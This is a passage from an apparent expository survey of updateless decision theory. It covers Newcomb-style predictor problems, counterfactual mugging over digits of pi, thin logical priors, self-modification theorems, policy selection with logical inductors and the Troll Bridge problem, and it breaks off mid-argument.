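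Leaving the simulation alone isn't always enough, because the agent must still find a reason to one-box before the simulation ends. Suppose Omega simulates the agent for N steps and fills the box only if it sees the agent one-box within them. Suppose also that N is a random number of 1,000 binary digits with no shorter description. Omega's program has to contain N, and a proof about that program has to quote the program, so every such proof is more than 1,000 binary digits long. An agent that tries all possible proofs in order of length would go through more than 2^1000 candidates before reaching the right one. That is more than N, so the simulation would end before the agent found the proof.

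### Dividing $10

Another defence of the problem is that it captures something about real bargaining, much as Newcomb's problem captures something about cooperation. The defence uses a game that Slepnev called the "stupid winner paradox". Soares and Fallenstein retell it, and *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gram_Stone, 2015) takes it from their retelling.

A human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise, neither receives anything. The agent can simulate the human completely. The human knows little about UDT except that it is a very good predictor, and reasons that if they write 9, the agent will foresee this and write 1, so the human writes 9. Against a 9, writing 1 gets the agent $1 and any other number gets it nothing, so the agent writes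 1. Two UDT agents would presumably have agreed on $5 each.

In Dai's account, the human reasons about the agent as Omega does in Drescher's problem. The agent is not updateless about logical facts, so it will work out what the human decides and choose the best reply. The human should therefore choose the demand that will leave them with the most money after the agent's best reply. Demanding all $10 would be riskier, because the agent would get nothing whatever it wrote and would have no reason to write 0.

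The agent does not have to be a perfect predictor for this to work. Gram_Stone considers a smaller game with numbers from 0 to 3, in which the human and the agent each ask for either $1 or $2. Asking for $1 gets the human $1 for certain. Asking for $2 gets the human $2 if the agent foresees it and asks for $1, and nothing otherwise. If the agent foresees the demand with probability p, asking for $2 gets the human an average of 2p dollars, which is more than $1 whenever p is greater than 1/2.

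Readers pointed out that Slepnev's game is closer to Chicken than to the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each wants the other to swerve but would rather swerve than crash. A driver who is known to be unable to swerve wins. One reader said that a rock resting on the accelerator would therefore beat any intelligent opponent, and another objected that a rock cannot win anything because it has no preferences. A third said that showing your move and leaving the room would have the same effect as the rock. The human in Slepnev's game does not have to do either, because the agent can predict the human's decision as soon as it is settled.

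The human foresees that the agent will write 1 as accurately as a perfect predictor would, but reaches that prediction differently from how the agent predicts the human. The agent computes what this particular human does and responds to it. The human relies on a general fact about how the agent responds to any answer, and can therefore choose which answer the agent responds to.

The two problems also differ in who receives the money the agent loses. In Drescher's problem, nobody receives the missing $999,000, so an agent that predictably one-boxed would gain it at no one's expense. In the demand game, the human receives the $4 that the agent loses relative to an even split. One reader suggested that the agent could turn itself into one that always writes 9. A human who knew this would have to write 1 to get anything, but two agents that both always wrote 9 would get nothing.

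### Does repetition help?

An agent that plays many games could learn from experience that one-boxers do better. Kosoy has argued that agents learn this against some predictors but not others.

Kosoy's argument uses infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning that she developed with Alex Appel. In an interview on AXRP, Daniel Filan's podcast about AI safety research, she says that the theory is meant for agents whose hypotheses are too simple to describe the world completely. She argues that a predicted agent is always in this position, because its environment contains a model of the agent, and the agent is too large to fit inside its own hypotheses. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis gives a probability to everything the agent might observe. In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, which can constrain some features of the world and leave the rest open. Kosoy's example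 is an infinite sequence of bits in which every second bit is 0. A hypothesis can specify this pattern and leave open the other bits, which may be too complex for any program to compute. The agent values such a hypothesis by the payoff it guarantees, however the open features turn out.

Kosoy claims that the theory gives the first fully formal treatment of a very large class of problems like Newcomb's. Demski asked her what it implies for Drescher's problem, in a repeated game with a predictor much slower than the agent. He worried that the agent might never settle on one choice, because whenever it two-boxed, it would be drawn to a hypothesis under which one-boxing brings more money, and whenever it one-boxed, it would be drawn to a hypothesis under which Omega's prediction is fixed and two-boxing adds $1,000.

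She replied that the result depends on how Omega predicts. If Omega learns from the agent's past choices, the agent converges to one-boxing. A weak predictor of this kind is simple enough for the agent's prior to contain a full description of it, so the agent learns that one-boxing for long enough will cause Omega to fill the box. If Omega analyses only the agent's source code, the agent converges to two-boxing.

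In the favourable case, the agent has an ordinary causal reason to one-box. Suppose Omega fills the box in each game if and only if the agent one-boxed in the previous game. Two-boxing gains $1,000 now and costs $1,000,000 in the next game, so a causal decision theorist would one-box too, unless it valued a dollar in the next game at less than a thousandth of a dollar now. The agent learns to influence later predictions but still has no influence over the current one.

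The result also depends on the payoffs. If Omega used the same rule in the half-or-all game, an agent that always took half would get $500 each time. An agent that alternated would do slightly better, averaging $502.50 per game. It would take all of a full box for $1,000, then half of the next box, which would hold only $10, for $5, and then find a full box again. A patient learner would therefore end up alternating, which would make Omega's prediction wrong every time.

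Demski then asked about an agent that cares little about the future. It might two-box in each game and yet wish it were the kind of agent that predictably one-boxes. Kosoy thought that such an agent should two-box, because it prefers the immediate gain, and that it would bind itself to one-boxing in the next game if it could do so in a way Omega could see.

Demski disagreed that the agent's impatience explained the result. If both parties have time to think before the first game, and Omega is a logical inductor that has the agent's source code and has learned from similar problems, Omega may predict correctly from the start. A one-boxing agent would then get more money in the first game, no matter how little it cared about later ones. Demski added that the incentive from future games disappears in the last game and, if everyone can see which game is last, also in the game before it, and so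 on back towards the beginning.

Kosoy questioned whether Omega could be right in the first game against a much more powerful agent, which could compute the prediction and do the opposite. Demski answered that the agent could do this but had no motive to, so Omega had no reason to expect it. Kosoy also asked how the agent would know before playing that Omega was reliable. If it had learned this from meeting many predictors in turn, it would also have learned to act as though one-boxing caused them to fill the box.

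The discussion led Kosoy to a setting in which the agent can simulate Omega and still one-boxes. At the start of each game, Omega sees the agent's internal state and tries to simulate what the agent will do. It succeeds unless the agent runs a program that is too expensive for Omega to run. The agent can then learn the hypothesis "if I run no expensive programs and I one-box, Omega will fill the box". This guarantees $1,000,000, which is the most the agent can get if it cannot trick Omega, so it converges to one-boxing. (Kosoy describes the game as a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which Omega cooperates if it predicts cooperation.)

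The agent may also learn exactly how Omega's prediction follows from the agent's state. This knowledge harms the agent in Drescher's problem but not here, because the hypothesis leaves open what the agent's state will be and so guarantees only the $1,000 that two-boxing pays when the box is empty. The agent acts on the hypothesis with the better guarantee. However, it needs many games to learn that hypothesis, so an agent that meets Omega only once can't learn it.

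### Reinforcement learners

Kosoy's agents are theoretical constructions. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) examines value-based reinforcement learners, which are widely used in practice. Such a learner estimates the reward each action brings, updates the estimate after each trial, and increasingly picks the action with the highest estimate, while occasionally trying the others.

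In some environments, rewards depend on the agent's policy, meaning the probabilities with which it chooses its actions, as well as on the action it takes. Driverless cars are an example. If drivers know that all cars of a certain type are cautious, they may cut in front of them more often. But if one car drove cautiously on random days, other drivers wouldn't know which days these were and would treat it the same on all of them. Comparing its cautious and bold days would therefore leave out the disadvantage of being known to be cautious.

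In their version of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box holds 10 or nothing and the other box holds 5. Let p be the probability with which the agent one-boxes. The predictor knows p and fills the box with probability p, whatever the agent then does. The average rewards are

one-boxing: 10p

two-boxing: 10p + 5

the policy as a whole: p · 10p + (1 − p)(10p + 5) = 5 + 5p

The best policy is to always one-box, which earns 10 per trial. But the learner compares actions rather than policies, and two-boxing earns 5 more than one-boxing at every value of p.

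Bell and colleagues prove that if such a learner settles on a policy, the policy must be ratifiable. A policy is ratifiable if every action it takes is among the best available, given that the agent is following that policy. The proof assumes that the learner eventually picks the action with the highest estimate almost all the time, and that its estimates become accurate if its policy settles. If the learner settled on a policy that took an inferior action, its estimates would come to reflect this, and it would move away from the policy. In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is always two-boxing, so the learner can settle only on the policy that earns 5.

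The half-or-all game gives a more extreme result. If Omega fills the box with probability p, the agent's own probability of taking half, then taking half earns 5 + 495p dollars on average and taking all earns twice as much. The only ratifiable policy is to always take all, which earns $10. The best policy takes half about 99.5% of the time and earns about $500. The learner can reach the same outcome as Demski's AI without a proof of the prediction or any idea that a predictor exists.

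The theorem holds only if the learner keeps trying both actions. If it stops trying the one it does not favour, its estimate for that action may stay wrong, and it can settle on one-boxing because it never finds out that two-boxing would add 5. The theorem also requires that the predictor cannot foresee individual choices. Bell and colleagues note that in most versions of Newcomb's problem, Omega predicts the action itself with some fixed accuracy, and the agent cannot make its choice unpredictable to Omega by randomising. This makes the problem an ordinary learning task in which one-boxing brings more money every time the agent compares the two actions. They consider their own version more realistic for AI systems, whose choices can be effectively random even though anyone with the source code can work out the probabilities.

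Some learners never settle on a policy. In Death in Damascus, Death predicts whether the agent will be in Damascus or Aleppo and goes to the same city. The only ratifiable policy, which is also the best one, is to choose each city half the time. A learner that nearly always picks the action with the highest estimated value cannot do this, so its policy keeps changing. Bell and colleagues also simulated learners that choose each action with a probability that rises with its estimated value. In a variant where being caught in Aleppo is less bad, the best policy is to go there two-thirds of the time. The simulated learners reliably found this policy if they became more decisive slowly enough.

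The result is consistent with Kosoy's because her agent plans ahead using a model in which today's choice affects tomorrow's prediction. In Bell and colleagues' Newcomb example, the learner treats each trial as separate and gives no weight to later ones. If Omega's prediction depended on the learner's last choice, and the learner kept track of that choice and gave enough weight to future rewards, the problem would be an ordinary learning task, and a standard algorithm could learn to one-box.

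A learner can also avoid the trap by assigning values to whole policies instead of single actions. It would one-box consistently for a while, then two-box consistently, and find that one-boxing earns 10 and two-boxing earns 5. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work in which such learners converge to the best of the policies they consider, as judged by evidential decision theory. They also cite recent methods that estimate a policy's value directly from its description, but say it remains to be seen how practical these are.

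## Why would an agent choose to disregard a theorem it has proved?

An agent that has worked out Omega's prediction could still choose its policy using the beliefs it had beforehand. Benson-Tilsen argues for this in *Open problem*, first with a coin toss and then with theorems. Before the toss, the agent would want its later self to keep acting as if the coin could land either way, and would bind or rewrite that later self if it could.

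### Before and after the toss

The example is counterfactual mugging, which comes from *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009). Nesov's version is the same as Dai's with heads and tails swapped, so Omega asks for the $100 on tails, and the $10,000 prize belongs to heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Once the coin has landed tails, paying loses $100 and refusing loses nothing.

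An agent that knew about the game in advance could sign a contract to forfeit $1,000 if it refused to pay Omega after tails. Paying would then be cheaper than refusing. Nesov rules this out by having the agent hear about the game only after the toss, so only its own way of making decisions can lead it to pay.

Benson-Tilsen explains the appeal of the contract as a conflict of goals between the earlier agent and the later one. Both value a dollar equally, but they assign different probabilities to the possible worlds, and those probabilities determine how much each will give up in one world for a gain in another. An agent that considers heads and tails equally likely will give up $100 on tails for anything over $100 on heads. Once it is certain of tails, it will give up nothing, however large the sum on heads. If the agent gains $10,000 on heads and pays $100 on tails, and heads has probability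 h, paying is worthwhile when 10,000h > 100(1 − h), or when h is above about 1%. An agent that glimpsed the coin and became 99.5% sure of tails would therefore refuse.

Benson-Tilsen calls these weights a "caring measure". The later agent no longer cares about the heads world, so the earlier agent has the same reason to restrain it as to restrain anyone else with conflicting aims. Such an agent is reflectively unstable, meaning it would change its own design if it could.

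Benson-Tilsen doubts that an agent's values and probabilities can be separated so neatly that it cares only about the real world and its probabilities reflect only ignorance about which world that is. An agent's observations always leave several worlds open, and it needs some weighting to trade them off. The weighting usually comes from a prior that favours simple worlds, and choosing such a prior is partly a value judgement.

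Updateless choice removes the conflict because the later agent chooses its policy using the earlier agent's prior. Both then do the same calculation, so the earlier agent no longer has this reason to sign a contract. Benson-Tilsen considers some form of this stability arguably necessary for a safe AI.

The stability argument shows only that an agent that refuses would earlier have wanted to be different, which does not prove to the later agent that it ought to pay. The $4,950 is an average that includes the heads world, and whether the agent should still count that world is in dispute. In Nesov's game, an agent that pays on tails ends up $100 poorer. A symmetrical version is harder to dismiss. In that version, Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then gives the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would also have paid on the other side. An agent that always pays leaves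 with $9,900 whichever way the coin lands, and an agent that always refuses leaves with nothing.

### A digit of π instead of a coin

*Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (Nesov, 2009) replaces the coin with the parity of the 10,000th decimal digit of π. The digit is 8, so Omega asks for $100. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, provided the agent would have paid in the even case. An agent that has not computed the digit gives each case a probability of 1/2, so a policy of paying is again worth $4,950. After the agent computes the digit, paying loses $100. An odd digit is logically impossible, whereas the coin could have landed the other way.

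Vladimir Slepnev sharpened the conflict in *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (Slepnev, 2012) by having one program write another. An AI that cannot compute the millionth digit of π must write a successor that can. The successor will face the mugging, and the AI will receive the proceeds. Only the successor's decision to pay or not matters, so the AI is in effect deciding whether to accept a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. An AI that gives each case a probability of 1/2 accepts, so it writes a successor that will pay Omega despite having a proof that the digit is even, and would do so if this were as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4. Slepnev found the conclusion startling, but he could not see how an AI willing to bet on digits of π could avoid it.

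One difficulty is defining the game. When a coin decides the outcome, Omega can find out what the agent would do on tails by running the agent's program with "tails" as input. An agent that computes the digit of π for itself receives no such input. Nesov proposes that Omega alter the agent's code so that the procedure for computing the digit returns the opposite answer, and then run the altered program. Suppose the digit is odd and the agent's program pays only if it finds an odd digit. The altered program finds an even digit and refuses, so the agent gets no prize. A reader objected that the result depends on how Omega alters the code, so no decision procedure could be stable against every such Omega. Nesov thought the alteration was fairly clear for a digit of π, because everything the agent knows about the digit comes from one procedure. Altering "1 is odd" would be much harder, since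 that fact affects so much else.

Readers of Slepnev's post suggested that Omega compare the lengths of proofs instead. If the digit is odd, "if the digit is even, the agent pays" and "if the digit is even, the agent refuses" are both true, because their premise is false. But one may have a short proof from the agent's code, while proving the other requires computing the digit first. Omega could then use the statement with the shorter proof. This fails if the digit's parity is easy to prove, though one reply was that such a digit makes a poor coin, because the agent would have known its parity before it had any reason to commit itself.

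Another reader thought that the comparison with a coin toss fails. An agent learns from a coin toss which of its possible worlds it is in, but a theorem gives it information about the whole collection of worlds, and so changes the value of every strategy. This reader tentatively concluded that the agent should not pay.

An agent that disregards a theorem in Slepnev's sense can still use it to carry out a policy, but does not use it to change the weights with which it compares policies. In *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (Slepnev, 2013), he wants an agent that pays in the mugging but computes the digit when offered an ordinary bet. Suppose the bet pays $100 for naming the digit's parity correctly and costs $100 for getting it wrong. Guessing is worth $0 on average. A policy of computing the digit and then naming its parity is worth $100, even under a prior that gives each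 parity a probability of 1/2, because the computation gives the right answer in both cases.

### Why theorems are harder to set aside than observations

An updateless agent can leave an observation out of its calculation, but a theorem can still affect the calculation through the prior, which the agent has to compute. In Fallenstein's construction, a longer list of theorems deletes more worlds, and in Demski's approximation, a longer search finds more contradictions. Benson-Tilsen says that a prior "incorporates a logical fact" when it starts to penalise worlds in which the fact is false. This can happen without the agent conditioning on anything.

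Benson-Tilsen's example uses a version of logical induction, a method that treats probabilities as prices in a market. The reasoner conditions on a fixed initial part of PA, just enough to define π and the number 10^100, and then assigns a probability to the 10^100th binary digit of π being 0. On day 10 this probability is around 1/2 at best. By about day 10^100 it is close to 1 or 0, depending on the actual digit. The axioms are the same on both days, but by the later one traders have had time to compute the digit, and their trades have moved the price.

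An agent that used the current prices as its prior could therefore agree to pay in a mugging over this digit on day 10 and refuse on day 10^100, even though no one had told it the digit. It also could not easily return to its earlier view. Once a computation has finished and given 0, the prices provide no reasonable estimate of what the reasoner would have believed if the result had been 1, and the agent would need one to give that case any weight.

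One commenter on Benson-Tilsen's post thought this hidden learning was an important problem, but more natural to study purely as a question about belief. Some traders may have their own aims and predict badly on purpose to influence whoever relies on the prices. A person would then have reason not to trust the market, even after it had run long enough to incorporate every logical fact the person knows. Someone replied that the question about belief is probably more widely useful, but that the decision problem has its own paradox, because the weights an agent gives to different worlds seem like they should stay fixed, yet they have to change as the agent learns mathematics.

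### What a thin prior would need

Benson-Tilsen calls the missing object a thin prior and lists four requirements for it. One is that the prior must be updateless, meaning that computing it more precisely must not bring in further logical facts. The logical inductor fails this requirement. Benson-Tilsen would accept a prior that is "updateless enough", perhaps judged by whether the resulting agent is stable.

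A designer could satisfy this requirement by stopping the inductor on day 10 and keeping its prices forever. But a thin prior must also account for the consequences of policies, and an inductor's early prices for those consequences may be almost anything. The first row of the half-or-all table, where the agent has no theorems, is a simple example of this failure. That agent does not know the prediction, yet it takes all because it sees no connection between its choice and the box. An agent with the same sort of prior would refuse to pay in the mugging, because the prior makes the prize equally likely either way. Demski said a prior without the proof would still need some structure, and facts that connect the prediction with the choice are part of that structure.

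The prior must also let the agent learn from computations, because the world is too complicated for an agent to plan everything in advance. Suppose a prior treats a digit of π and the output of the agent's program for computing it as independent. Whatever the program prints, the agent still assigns probability 1/2 to the digit being even, so computing the digit before the ordinary bet looks no better to it than guessing. An agent that never revised this prior would be stable, but it couldn't use the results of its calculations.

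Finally, Benson-Tilsen wants the prior to be thin and not merely small. A small prior is a finite set of beliefs that the agent computes once and then uses to decide which computation to run next. The result of that computation determines what to do after it, and so on. For example, an agent might think for ten days, write the best successor it can and hand over control. Such an agent is probably stable, but somewhat trivially, because all we can say about it is that it does whatever looked best at one particular moment. A small prior would be acceptable if it contained enough for the agent to learn from later computations and its designers understood it well enough.

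In mathematical terms, a thin prior could be a single probability distribution over all ways of marking sentences true or false. Benson-Tilsen also considers a more general form, with a separate distribution P[r] for each list r of computed results. P[r] is the agent's best guess about a world in which computations turn out as r specifies, even if they actually turn out differently. If these distributions always satisfy

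P[r and ψ](φ) = P[r](φ and ψ) / P[r](ψ)

they amount to one distribution with ordinary conditioning. If they do not, the agent has more freedom. Another option is to have a separate distribution for each action. The distribution for "half" could then make the box full while the one for "all" made it nearly empty, which conditioning does not allow once the agent is certain of the contents. Benson-Tilsen does not say how to choose such distributions, and suspects that the choice may depend partly on human judgement.

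Slepnev's workshop notes contain an early candidate he developed with Paul Christiano. They first tried to build theories one axiom at a time, checking only for short contradictions, but this could produce a theory that accepted neither a sentence nor its negation. They settled on using several incomplete theories, such as PA plus the axiom "the digit is even" and PA plus "the digit is odd". One of these is inconsistent, but the shortest proof of a contradiction may be very long.

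The agent draws random proofs in these theories, with a probability that depends on length, and discards the invalid ones. For each program B that the agent could run, the probability that B yields a payoff u is the share of proofs ending in "if the agent runs B, the payoff is u" among all proofs that end in some payoff for B. Short proofs in the inconsistent theory can describe what would happen if the digit had the other parity. According to Slepnev, an agent with suitable theories and weights pays in the mugging but computes the digit for the ordinary bet. The designer still has to choose the theories, which determine the facts that the agent will treat as open.

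*Naturalistic Logical Updates*, a later post that builds on these notes, instead proposes a prior meant to endorse the changes that come from learning more logic. This would remove the earlier agent's reason to prevent them.

### When updateless agents keep their own design

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, give conditions under which an updateless agent does not want to change its design. They describe their proofs as mathematical sketches. A policy in their model is a table with one action for each observation, and some actions are self-modifications that force particular entries in the table. Every self-modification has a lookalike that changes nothing. For example, a robot can pretend to solder its own circuits. Any policy that includes self-modifications therefore has a counterpart that behaves the same way but uses only the lookalikes and has the forced entries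 written in from the start.

The simplest theorem is about UDT 1.1, Dai's later version of the theory, which chooses the whole table at once. The theorem assumes that a policy's value depends only on how the agent ends up behaving. A policy that includes self-modification is then worth exactly as much as one that produces the same behavior without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. In the mugging, for example, the agent gains nothing by forcing itself to pay instead of having a policy of paying.

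Demski and colleagues are not satisfied with this result, because an agent that makes every decision in one calculation has no later decisions to trust. A realistic agent must do some new thinking in each situation. Dai's original version, UDT 1.0, is closer to this because it chooses only the action for the observation it has made. But it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent presses a red or a green button, forgets which it pressed, and then chooses again, knowing that this is the second time. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and otherwise nothing. If it thinks its other self presses red with probability r, then its expected payoff is 5r for red and 10(1 − r) for green, so it presses red whenever r is above 2/3. An agent that foresaw this would have a reason to turn itself into UDT 1.1.

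According to the most detailed theorem, UDT 1.0 does not strictly prefer any self-modification if several assumptions hold. Each self-modification changes one entry and cannot trigger others. The agent values forcing an entry the same as learning that it would have made that choice anyway. It knows that it follows UDT 1.0, but not which actions it will take as a result, and it expects no coordination failures of the red-and-green kind. Forcing a particular later action can then be worth no more than taking the best one, which the agent already expects to do.

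That last step also requires the agent to value "whichever action turns out to be best" at least as highly as it would value that action if it knew which one it was. Demski and colleagues call this assumption rather strong, and compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is.

These theorems compare policies using one fixed prior, so they do not settle what happens when the agent adds theorems to the prior while computing it. Demski and colleagues want such an agent to treat the results of its thinking as an updateless agent treats evidence. Their example is a mugging for $10 with a prize of $100, in which the coin may be biased and every degree of bias is equally likely. Omega first shows the agent some sample tosses. Suppose Omega assumes the agent saw these same tosses when it works out whether the agent would have paid. The agent should then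 use them to estimate the bias, and pay unless the losing side has a probability above 10/11.

Suppose Omega instead averages over the sample tosses the agent might have seen, and awards the prize with a probability equal to the agent's overall chance of paying. If a particular set of tosses has probability s, paying after seeing it raises the agent's overall chance of paying by s. That increase is worth ½ × $100 × s = $50s and costs at most $10s, so the agent should pay whichever tosses it sees. An updateless agent therefore acts as if it had updated unless it has a reason not to. This would also limit the harm from a poor prior, and Demski and colleagues consider the early beliefs of a logical inductor terrible.

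With calculations, it is less clear what counts as evidence. A day of thinking can change many of a logical inductor's prices, so the agent's observation would have to be its complete list of prices. But a sentence that records the whole list is much longer than any sentence that has a price at the time, and the agent cannot plan for future beliefs that it assigns no probability. In unpublished work that the paper describes, Sam Eisenstat extends the prices to these long sentences so that conditioning today's prices on tomorrow's list gives tomorrow's prices. One solution to his equations makes the agent certain that its prices will never change, so any actual change has probability 0. Demski and colleagues therefore think the method needs further conditions. They conjecture, but have not proved, that some version of these conditions would make UDT 1.0 work for agents that are uncertain about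 logic.

### A theorem that was there from the start

Benson-Tilsen allows a thin prior to contain some logical facts from the outset. The agent will not pay in a mugging that depends on one of these facts, and Benson-Tilsen thinks this is fine. The instability comes only from learning new facts. If an agent has always known that the 10,000th digit of π is even, no earlier version of it gave any weight to the odd case, so no version has a reason to bind another.

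Demski's AI, which faces the half-or-all box, is in the same position because its database has contained the proof of Omega's prediction from the start. It sees no reason to delete the theorem and no gain in modifying itself to take half, so it remains stable and receives $10.

In the mugging, an agent that has always known the digit is even saves $100 by refusing, but in the half-or-all game, the AI loses $490 because of its built-in proof. A stability test doesn't detect this loss because it compares an agent only with its own earlier and later versions, and every version of this AI was certain about the box.

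Arguably, the AI's prior fails a different requirement, that it include knowledge of the consequences of policies. Benson-Tilsen says only that it should do so "in some sense". If the consequences of taking half include what Omega would have done for an AI that takes half, the prior is wrong about them, and the proof does not belong in a thin prior. If they are only what the prior implies once the AI conditions on taking half, the prior is right about them, because taking half then yields $5. The first reading would exclude the harmful proof, but the designer would have to recognise such proofs before adding them to the database.

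The designer may also be uncertain about the prediction when the AI is not. A designer who gives the AI a large mathematics database, without knowing that it contains a proof about Omega, is in much the same position as the earlier agent in the stability argument. They would expect $500 from an AI that disregards the proof and $10 from one that uses it. In his workshop notes, Slepnev suggests that an agent should inherit its logical prior from its creators, who lacked the computing power to settle these questions.

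## Can the agent choose its policy before it works out the prediction?

If a designer froze a logical inductor on day 10, the agent would not know Omega's prediction, but it also could never use what the inductor would have worked out later. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (Demski, 2017) proposes an agent that uses the early beliefs only to choose a policy. The policy then determines how the agent uses the inductor's much later beliefs, including those about Omega.

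This differs from an earlier attempt to build an updateless agent out of inductors. According to *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors*, that agent was updateless about which logical theory it was in, but it needed to be updateless about the results of computations.

### How policy selection works

The agent faces a numbered series of decision problems, and in problem n it has time to run the inductor up to day n. The designer picks a function f that grows much more slowly than n, such as f(n) = log n. In problem n, the agent

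1. runs the inductor to day f(n);
2. uses that day's prices to estimate how well each policy on a list would do;
3. chooses the policy with the highest estimate, or occasionally a random one;
4. runs the inductor on to day n and gives the new prices to the policy, which returns an action.

In symbols, with m standing for f(n):

best(n) = the policy p in Πₙ with the highest value of E_m( U(x) | f(x) = m and policy(x) = p )

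policy(n) = a random policy from Πₙ if the agent explores in problem n, and best(n) otherwise

A(n) = the action that policy(n) returns when given Pₙ

Πₙ is the list of policies, which are programs that take a set of prices and return an action. Pₙ is the full set of prices on day n, U(x) is the agent's utility in problem x, and E_m is an expected value according to the prices on day m. The agent still evaluates its options by conditioning on them, as an evidential agent does, but its options are whole policies and it uses early beliefs to evaluate them.

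The first line uses x instead of n because n can be too long to appear in any sentence that has a price on day m. If f(n) is the base-2 logarithm of n, rounded down, then f(n) is 40 for every n from about 1.1 trillion to 2.2 trillion. On day 40, the agent estimates how well a policy does in some problem from this range, without knowing which one. Demski expects this to do little harm, since the policy can use the true n when the agent acts.

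Exploration gives the agent evidence about policies that it would not otherwise choose. Whether it explores has to look random on day f(n). One way to do this is to make the sentence "the agent explores in problem n" true exactly when the sentence's price on day f(n) is below 1 cent. If the price were reliably below 1 cent, the sentence would always be true and traders would profit by buying it. In the long run the price therefore stays close to 1 cent, and the agent explores in roughly 1% of problems. However, an Omega that can run the inductor to day f(n) can still work out when the agent explores.

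The list of policies has to grow with n so that it eventually includes the best one, but it must not grow too fast. When an agent picks the highest of many rough estimates, it tends to pick one that is too high. Suppose the chosen policy's estimate is typically $5 too high. A trader may be unable to tell which policy will have the highest estimate, but it can find all those within $1 of the highest and bet that each estimate is too high. Such bets correct the estimates, provided the list grows slowly enough for a trader to make them. Demski thinks some rate of growth would work, but does not calculate it.

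Under one policy, the agent takes whichever action looks best on day n, and so behaves like an agent that updates on everything. Under another, it takes half of the money regardless. A policy could in principle respond to every price in the market, but it would then be enormous. *Predictable Exploration*, an earlier post by Demski, suggests that an agent could gain a lot from policies about a few key beliefs, but leaves open how policies could sensibly be represented.

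### A predictor with less time than the agent

In LaVictoire's version of the agent-simulates-predictor problem, the agent could search through more proofs than Omega, but Omega had stronger axioms. Demski's version needs them to differ only in how long they can run a logical inductor, because an inductor with enough time learns to trust stronger proof systems. The agent can run the inductor to day n, while Omega can run it only to an earlier day, g(n).

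Suppose the agent faces the half-or-all box in problem 2^40, with f(n) = log₂ n and g(n) = √n. Each day is a stage of the inductor's computation.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 40 | The agent's early beliefs determine its policy |
| 1,048,576 | Omega has worked out the policy and puts in $1,000 or $10 |
| About 1.1 trillion | The agent knows the prediction and does what the policy prescribes |

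On day 40, the agent does not know what Omega will predict. If its prices connect the prediction with its policy, "always take half" is worth about $500 and "always take all" about $10, so it chooses to take half. Omega has time to repeat the day-40 calculation, find this policy, and easily predict its result. By the last day, the agent is certain that the box holds $1,000, but it still takes half.

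The agent can learn the connection by exploring, because Omega can foresee which random policy it tries and respond to it.

This works only if f(n) is small enough compared with g(n) that Omega has time to follow the choice of policy and work out what it leads to. If f(n) were larger than g(n), the agent could already know Omega's output when it chose its policy, and it would be no better off than the AI with the theorem in its database. Even when f(n) is small enough, Omega may make mistakes in early problems, before it has learned the agent's habits.

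An agent can do slightly better than by always one-boxing if Omega uses a threshold. Suppose that in Newcomb's problem Omega fills the box whenever it thinks the agent is at least 95% likely to one-box. The agent can one-box with a probability just above 95%, randomizing with facts that Omega has no time to compute, and collect an average of nearly $1,000,050. If Omega instead fills the box in proportion to its confidence, the best policy is to always one-box.

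An agent that searches for proofs cannot easily copy this method. It would have to decide early enough for Omega to prove what it does, but late enough to have checked that Omega's proofs are reliable. Because of Löb's theorem, probably no moment satisfies both conditions.

### Muggings, blackmail and flowers

An agent that uses policy selection also pays in a counterfactual mugging over a digit of π, as long as the digit is too hard to compute by day f(n). Both parities look equally likely on that day, so the agent chooses a policy of paying, and it hands over the $100 even though it has computed the digit by day n. If the inductor can work out the digit by day f(n), the agent refuses. With a slower f, the agent also pays in muggings over easier digits, but it chooses its policies from cruder beliefs. Demski regards this as a real trade-off, since someone who wants to pay in muggings over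 easier facts has to accept "crazier possibilities".

In the discussion of the post, Stuart Armstrong asked whether the agent could look for muggings at the very beginning and commit as soon as it found one. Demski answered that the inductor's initial beliefs would be too poor to recognise a mugging or to work out what to do about it. He also doubted that information divides neatly into things to ignore and things to update on. A policy can prescribe any response to a piece of information, including ignoring it.

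A problem called XOR blackmail shows a different advantage of choosing early. A predictor sends the agent a letter asking for money if exactly one of two things is true: a rare disaster will occur, or the agent will pay on receiving the letter. An evidential agent that has received the letter pays, because paying would mean that there is no disaster. But the agent's policy only affects when the letter comes. The letter comes when there is no disaster if the policy is to pay, and when there is one if the policy is to refuse. The disaster is equally likely under both policies, so an agent that chooses its policy early chooses to refuse.

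The flower-planting agent is less straightforward. Its creator wants it to plant flowers but gives it some arbitrary utility function, and runs it only after checking from its code that it will predictably plant them. Planting lowers the agent's utility, but never having existed would be worse. If the agent doesn't know on day f(n) whether it exists, it chooses to plant, because that policy makes its existence more likely. But a designer would quite naturally give the inductor the agent's sensory data or axioms about the agent. The agent can then infer from the start that it exists, so planting seems to lower its utility with no benefit in return.

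An AI whose designer put a proof of Omega's output in its database is in the same position. It has the theorem from day 1, so it cannot choose f first. Policy selection can protect the agent only from what it calculates later.

### Troll Bridge

Demski was fairly sure that policy selection fails in one problem for any f that keeps growing. In that problem, an agent can stay where it is or cross a bridge with a troll under it. The troll blows up the bridge exactly when the agent crosses while exploring.

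| | The agent is not exploring | The agent is exploring |
|---|---|---|
| It stays | 5 | 5 |
| It crosses | 10 | 0 |

The agent does best by crossing whenever it is not exploring. An agent that starts pessimistic may never discover this, because it crosses only while exploring, when the bridge always blows up. Many learning methods share this weakness, and an optimistic prior would usually fix it. But Demski argues, using ideas he credits mainly to Sam Eisenstat, that even an agent that begins by crossing safely ends up refusing to cross.

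Let B be the statement "if the agent crosses in problem n, it gets 0".

1. Suppose the inductor has a proof of B by day f(n).
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses. Then either it is exploring or its best policy is to cross.
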